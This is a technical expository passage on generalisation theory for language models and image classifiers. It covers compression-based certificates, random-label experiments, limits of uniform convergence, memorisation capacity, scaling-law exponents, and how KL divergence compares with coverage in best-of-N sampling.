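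They then put the code length into the inequality of Finzi and colleagues. On OpenWebText, split into single characters from a set of 96, uniform guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats per character. With 2 billion characters of data, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. With 20 characters per parameter, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats for the largest model. Solving the inequality for the code length that gives this gap yields less than half a bit per parameter. A code using 4 bits per parameter would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats, even if rounding did not increase the loss.

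Qiu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text split into ordinary tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, the models' certificates were again tighter than those from an ideal 4-bit code, and they tightened with scale. Except in the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the certified gap goes to zero. This is an extrapolation, but unlike the earlier one, it starts from valid codes.

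Larger models also needed shorter codes to reach a given loss, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this to the extra computation that larger models use in decoding. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew faster, and the bound was tightest after about one pass. The code never gets shorter, even if the student forgets what it learned earlier, so a rising bound does not prove that the true loss is rising.

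### Which model, and which contexts

Every non-vacuous bound here applies to a substitute for the model that ordinary training produces. Lotfi and colleagues' document bounds apply to a network trained under severe compression, and those of Finzi and colleagues apply to a rounded copy of the trained model. Qiu and colleagues' bounds apply to the student, and their code gives no bound for the teacher.

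For log loss, the certified model also includes the smoothing. With c = 1/9, α is about 0.1, so about one in ten tokens sampled from this model would be drawn at random from the entire vocabulary. The fluent samples come from the unsmoothed model, whose log loss is not certified. The short codes of Qiu and colleagues reduce α to less than 2% in the 247-million-parameter example. Error rates need no smoothing because they already lie between 0 and 1. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model at 2 bits per weight, Lotfi and colleagues certify that the top prediction is wrong at most 48% of the time, averaged over contexts in the Amber text.

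All the token-level bounds apply only to contexts from the evaluated text. If that text contains a news article, for example, the bounds cover how well the model would predict if the next word at each point in the article were redrawn from the source, but not how well it would predict an article that opens differently. The document-level bounds do cover new documents, but nobody has obtained a useful one for a model that writes well.

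Lotfi and colleagues argue that the restricted average is still informative, because many words could follow a typical context and a model that only repeats its training text would fail. They estimated this average for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA 2 in place of the true source. The average had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with perplexity. But there were only four models and they all improve with size, so almost any quantity that falls with size would correlate this strongly. The certified bounds rose with model size, from 5.27 nats for the smallest GPT-2 model to 7.26 for the largest they certified.

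The restricted average is close to what users want in antibody design, where biologists start from a known sequence of amino acids and look for promising changes at particular positions. For a 94-million-parameter model of antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues computed an upper bound of 1.12 nats on this loss, compared with 3.37 nats for uniform guessing.

None of these bounds limits errors in text the model generates, where its own earlier tokens become the context. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives PAC-Bayes bounds for generated answers. They bound the expected reward of models fine-tuned with LoRA when an automatic checker scores the final response.

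### Certificates and held-out tests

A held-out test gives a tighter bound with less effort. With 10,000 independent documents not used in training and the loss capped at 13 nats, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true loss is within about 0.16 nats of the measured loss at 95% confidence. This result applies to new documents and requires no compression. To the extent that Meta did not train on the Amber text, the LLaMA certificates also amount to a held-out test, with an unnecessary penalty added. In single-pass training, the loss on each new batch before the model trains on it is also a held-out measurement.

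Compression bounds are more useful as explanations. A held-out test can show that a model's gap is small but not why, whereas a compression bound derives the small gap from a low training loss and a short code. The short code also rules out that the model got its low loss by storing much of its training text, because that would require a long code. Researchers can also measure the code length and study how it changes with model size or repeated data.

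The bounds also remain valid when developers use the training data to choose among many models, whereas a test set gradually loses its independence if developers consult it for every choice. But both methods assume that future text comes from the same source as the data, and the token-level bounds also require the contexts to be the same as those in the data.

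## Experiments and loss curves set against the bounds

The certificates computed for language models apply to smoothed, rounded or specially trained copies of the models. Experiments on ordinary trained networks avoid that limitation but usually test the theory at only one point. The earliest tested uniform convergence on images instead of text.

### Networks that fit random labels

In the classical account, a class of rules generalises because it is too limited to fit everything. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this could explain why image classifiers generalise. (The weighted bounds for maximum likelihood are by a different Zhang.) They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and trained standard networks with the same settings as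 for the true labels. The table gives the accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay.

| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

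On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Both runs used the same model class, sample size and optimiser, so a bound that depends only on these can't be below 90 points for either run. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random signs, which is almost exactly what the random-label run tested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must be close to 1, its largest possible value, for these networks.

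The Inception network reached 85.8% test accuracy without weight decay or data augmentation and 89.1% with both, so the classical account can't rely on them to explain most of the network's ability to generalise. Small networks can also memorise their training labels. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights.

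### When every learned rule is good and the bound still fails

A natural response is to apply uniform convergence to a smaller class containing only the rules that training finds. Many researchers did so by bounding the size of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how the resulting generalisation bounds change as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training once the correct digit's score exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the examples.

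The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds have √n in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator grew faster than √n. The product of the layers' norms, for example, grew in proportion to n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the size of the effect depends on how the network is trained.

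Nagarajan and Kolter then prove that in some settings no choice of norm would help. As a simplified example, suppose every input has a mirror image that is equally likely, and no particular input is likely to appear twice. A learner produces a rule that is right everywhere except on the mirror images of its own training inputs, so its true error is practically zero. For any training set S, the mirrored set is just as likely, and the rule learned from it is wrong on every example in S. Uniform convergence requires the error on S to be close to the true error for every rule the learner might produce, including this one, so it can only give a bound of about 1.

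They show that this kind of failure occurs for a linear classifier and for wide neural networks trained by gradient descent. Even if the class contains only rules that training can produce and whose true error is at most ε, the bound is at least 1 − ε. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training uses explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that a binary class is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, learnability concerns a whole learning problem, while the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution. An algorithm can do well on photographs even though it would fail on some other distributions.

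The more precise reply is that the argument relies on a harmless kind of gap, since the troublesome rule in the mirror example looks much worse on S than it really is. A guarantee only has to exclude rules that look better than they are, so it only needs to bound true error minus training error. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that no result like Nagarajan and Kolter's is possible for one-sided bounds of this kind. If every rule in the class has a true error of at most ε, no rule's true error can exceed its training error by more than ε.

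That settles the logical question but explains little, because restricting the class to rules with a small true error assumes what the bound was supposed to prove. One-sided bounds can also fail for classes defined in other ways. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this for a linear regression with a few useful features and very many irrelevant ones, where the class contains all predictors whose weights are no larger than those of the trained solution. As the number of irrelevant features and then the sample size grow, the largest one-sided gap in this class becomes infinite, although the trained solution predicts well.

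### Charging for the rule instead of the class

Bounds based on description length do not require a small class. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate the version for rules that make no training errors. If a code fixed in advance describes such a rule in L bits, the rule's true error is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. Making the class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to L.

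Such a bound does distinguish the two runs on CIFAR-10. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the training images, so under any code almost all labellings take about 166,000 bits to describe. The bound for a rule that fits random labels is then 2.3, which is vacuous, as it should be. If a rule with a 10,000-bit description fitted the true labels, its bound would be 14%. The random-label experiment therefore refutes explanations based on the class alone, but not those based on the rule that training found.

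Whether training finds rules with short descriptions is a separate question. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many recent explanations call a trained network "simple" because of a property such as small weights, without a theorem that connects this property to generalisation. The objection is fair for small weights. It is weaker for a code fixed before training, because a theorem does connect short code length to generalisation, but it still applies to the claim that gradient descent prefers networks with short codes.

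The theory also doesn't supply the justification that the choice of code needs. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with outputs in the same range, that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, fits the three observations equally well and maps 0 to 9. The first function belongs to the class a₁x + a₀ and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have 361 members, so learning theory gives them the same bound on the generalisation gap. A low training error and a short code are enough for a guarantee, but whether a given code suits images or text is an empirical question.

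The guarantee also covers only data from the training distribution. Yang and colleagues compare a model that reads its entire chain of reasoning with one that solves each subproblem in a separate context. The first model needed more data to match the second on new examples from the training distribution, and it failed on chains only modestly longer than those in training, where the second stayed accurate. The first model can fit the training data by copying a value that happens to appear nearby, and this shortcut may well have a shorter description than the correct rule.

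### How much text a transformer can memorise

A language model faces a harder memorisation task than an image classifier because it must produce a whole distribution over tokens for each context. In *Next-token prediction capacity*, Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) study how many different contexts a transformer can handle when the next-token distribution it must match for each one is arbitrary. A distribution over V tokens has V − 1 free numbers, which suggests that a model can match about one context for every V − 1 parameters. They prove that no model whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters can match more contexts than this, and that a transformer with a single attention layer comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided the hidden and output layers after attention hold at least a fixed share of its parameters.

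The construction has three steps:

1. Self-attention with almost any weights turns each distinct context into a distinct number.
2. A wide hidden layer turns these numbers into vectors that are linearly independent.
3. The output layer then only has to solve a system of linear equations, which has a solution for any target distributions.

A plain weighted average of the tokens works as well as attention in the first step, so the capacity to memorise doesn't explain why transformers outperform simpler models.

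Madden and colleagues also tested whether training can reach this capacity. They took between 100 and 1,000 children's stories from TinyStories and cut each to ten tokens, which left 377 to 2,637 distinct contexts. The number of parameters needed to come within 1% of the lowest possible training loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of contexts.

By this measure, GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000, can match arbitrary next-token distributions for only about 2,500 contexts. This understates how much it can memorise, because most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, and the model needs to store only one token for each. But at 32 bits per parameter, the model holds 4 billion bits, and a token drawn at random from the vocabulary takes 15.6 bits, so it could store at most 254 million random tokens, less than 3% of the 9 billion in OpenWebText.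 GPT-2 small therefore could not memorise a random text as long as its usual training corpus, whereas the small Inception network could memorise all its random labels.

### One pass through the data

Pre-training usually goes through the corpus about once. The weights before each update depend only on earlier batches, so if the sequences are independent, the loss on the new batch is an unbiased estimate of the true loss at that moment. With 500 sequences per batch and losses that vary between sequences by about 0.5 nats per token, one batch gives the true loss to within about 0.02 nats and the average of 100 batches to within about 0.002. Duplicated documents make the estimate somewhat less reliable, because a batch that contains a copy of earlier text isn't entirely new.

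Under these conditions, there is little gap between training and test loss to explain. The random-label puzzle also disappears. The networks of Zhang and colleagues began to fit random labels only after several passes through the same images. In a single pass, a network would predict each random label before training on it, so the accuracy of those predictions would stay at 10%. The theory instead has to explain why the loss on new text falls, and how fast.

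Chen and colleagues analyse one-pass stochastic gradient descent for autoregressive linear models, whose features are fixed. If the true distribution is in the class and the weights have norm at most 1, the KL divergence of the successive models, averaged over n sequences, is at most

4/(ηn) + 2ησ².

Here η is the learning rate, which can be at most 1/(2HB²), and B limits the size of the features. The variance σ² is the sum, over the tokens of a sequence, of how unpredictable each token's features are given the text before it, so it is small if only a few tokens are hard to predict. With H = 1,000, B = 1 and σ² = 10, the best bound is 0.09 nats per sequence for 100,000 sequences and 0.018 for a million. For large n the bound falls like 1/√n, but for small n the limit on the learning rate makes it depend on the sequence length.

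### Measured and theoretical rates

The best-known measurement for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 to plan Chinchilla. They fitted the loss per token as 1.69 nats plus a term that falls with the number of parameters and a term that falls with the number of training tokens, D. The data term, 410.7 × D^(−0.28), is 0.16 nats for the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2024 and estimated the exponent at about −0.37.

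The table compares these exponents with rates from the theory. The errors are of different kinds, so the table shows only how fast each one falls.

| Source of the rate | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite class that contains the truth | 1 | 2 times |
| One-pass gradient descent on linear models, long run | 0.5 | 4 times |
| MNIST test error | 0.43 | 5 times |
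| Chinchilla data, re-analysis | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Chinchilla data, original fit | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Rules shared by all documents in the two-factor model, ten-dimensional embeddings | 0.09 | 2,048 times |

For classes too rich for the 1/n rate, Chen and colleagues give a general formula. If the logarithm of the covering number grows like (1/ε)^p as the precision ε gets finer, the main term in the error of maximum likelihood falls like n^(−1/(p+1)). The observed exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 correspond to p = 2.6 and p = 1.7. But nobody has measured p for a language model, so the formula can fit these exponents but does not predict them.

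Slow rates can also come from the data. Suppose text contains many independent rules, a learner masters each one from a single example, and the kth most common rule appears with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). After n examples, the learner has seen most rules with frequency above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+a)). The total frequency of the unseen rules, and therefore the learner's error, is proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)). For a = 0.39, the error falls as n^(−0.28). No learner could do much better, because the error comes entirely from rules that have not yet appeared.

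This example also shows why a slow loss curve is compatible with the 1/n theorems. If there are finitely many rules, each with two possible forms, then ln|Π| is proportional to the number of rules, and the bound ln|Π|/n is uninformative until n exceeds ln|Π|. Until then, the error can fall slowly, at a rate determined by the rules' frequencies.

A rough calculation puts Chinchilla in this regime. The Bayesian mixture over a well-specified class has a total excess loss of at most ln|Π|, however long it trains. If we treat the original fit as the loss curve of a single run, the total excess due to limited data grows like D^0.72 and reaches about 320 billion nats at 1.4 trillion tokens. For a class of models with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, ln|Π| is 776 billion nats. The measured curve is therefore consistent with the bound, though the total excess was still growing.

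### Longer paths through a graph

Chen and colleagues also measured the coverage profile in the graph task where they found that the KL divergence grows in proportion to path length. The coverage profile is the probability that a sequence drawn from the true distribution P is at least N times more likely under P than under the trained model π. It matters for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. If the model assigns good answers much less than 1/N of their probability under P, N attempts will probably miss them.

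Coverage is at most KL/(ln N − 1), but it can be small even when the KL divergence is large. Wherever P(y) is at least N times π(y), √P − √π is at least (1 − 1/√N)√P. Squaring this inequality and summing over all such y shows that coverage is at most 2h²/(1 − 1/√N)², or 2.5h² for N = 100. So the Hellinger theorem already bounds coverage without a factor of H. Chen and colleagues prove that for maximum likelihood the main part of the bound also shrinks as N grows.

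The prompt in their task lists the connections of a graph whose nodes lie in layers, and the model has to write a path from a start node to a target. Each intermediate layer has four nodes, some of which are dead ends. The researchers trained small transformers on graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, using three kinds of graph:

- In 94% of graphs, only one path leads to the target.
- In 5%, half the layers offer two usable nodes, and a rule based on whether the node numbers are odd or even determines the right choice.
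- In 1%, four layers offer two usable nodes, and the source chooses at random.

The second and third kinds were designed to be too hard to learn from the 512,000 training examples. The median coverage at the end of training, taken over 16 runs per path length, did not depend on path length, but the KL divergence did.

The design makes this outcome likely. Suppose a model solves the easy graphs and guesses at each choice in the hard ones. With 8 layers it has four choices to make and gives the right path a probability of 1/16, while with 24 layers it has twelve and the probability is 1/4,096. The hard graphs then add 0.14 nats to the overall KL divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24. But they contribute 5% to coverage at N = 10 in both cases, because coverage counts each failure once. The experiment illustrates how a few hard prompts can inflate the KL divergence, but it can't show how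 much of the KL divergence on real text arises this way, because the researchers chose the share of hard graphs.

A better predictor could have avoided this growth in KL divergence. The rule depends on a single odd-or-even property of the whole graph, so the first correct choice determines all the others. A model that gave each option 50% at the first choice and then followed the pattern would lose only 0.69 nats on a hard graph of any length, as would the mixture that updates its weights within a sequence. The growth suggests that the trained networks did not learn to do this. Training also made about ten passes over the data, so the networks may have memorised examples and, as a result, given high probability to wrong choices on new graphs.

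For some training methods, coverage depends on length. Chen and colleagues construct a class for which one-pass gradient descent with a constant learning rate has a coverage profile of at least order H/(n ln N). The gradient grows with H on some prompts, which forces a small learning rate and makes learning slow on others. Dividing each batch's gradient by roughly its own size removes the factor H from their upper bound. The experiments used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales updates in a loosely similar way.

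### Lower loss and worse answers

In a second experiment, the KL divergence fell throughout training while coverage improved and then got worse. Each graph had four valid paths. In 90% of graphs the source picked one of them by an odd-or-even rule, and in the other 10% it used the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the calculation was too hard for the network to learn. Chen and colleagues first trained the model on a broader mixture of graphs and then fine-tuned it on this one, with new examples in every batch.

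An idealised version explains the result. A model that can't tell the two kinds of graph apart has to divide its probability between the two candidate paths. The table compares an even split with the split that minimises the KL divergence.

| | 50% on each path | 90% on the common path, 10% on the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Failure rate with 1 attempt | 50% | 18% |
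| Failure rate with 3 attempts | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| Failure rate with 5 attempts | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Failure rate with 10 attempts | 0.1% | 3.5% |

The model with the lower KL divergence is better for up to three attempts and worse from four onwards. Likewise, in measurements on saved versions of the trained model, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Choosing a version through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, designed to favour good coverage, gave better results than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

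Studies of real language models have found similar mismatches. Chen et al. cite four, one by Liu et al. from 2022 and three from 2025, by Springer et al., Lourie et al. and Zeng et al. In these studies pre-training loss did not reliably predict performance on later tasks, and lower loss sometimes went with worse performance. *Overtrained language models are harder to fine-tune*, the paper by Springer et al., is named after its finding. The closest parallel is a 2025 study led by a different Chen, which found that the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts can fall as training continues and the loss improves.

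Other researchers have found loss to be a good guide to downstream performance. Gadre and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict downstream performance from pre-training loss, and Huang and colleagues summed up their results in the title *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. These findings are compatible with those above if loss separates models of very different quality but says less about models whose losses are close. If a skill affects one token in a thousand, lowering the loss on those tokens by one nat lowers the average loss by only 0.001 nats, which a small change in the loss on other tokens can hide.

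The graph experiments show one possible cause of the mismatches, but they can't establish that it occurs in large models. Real fine-tuning also changes the distribution of prompts and the model's weights, whereas the graph model was trained and tested on the same kind of prompt. Researchers also can't compute the KL divergence or the coverage profile on web text, so when a model with a lower loss gives worse answers, they can't check directly which of the two went wrong.
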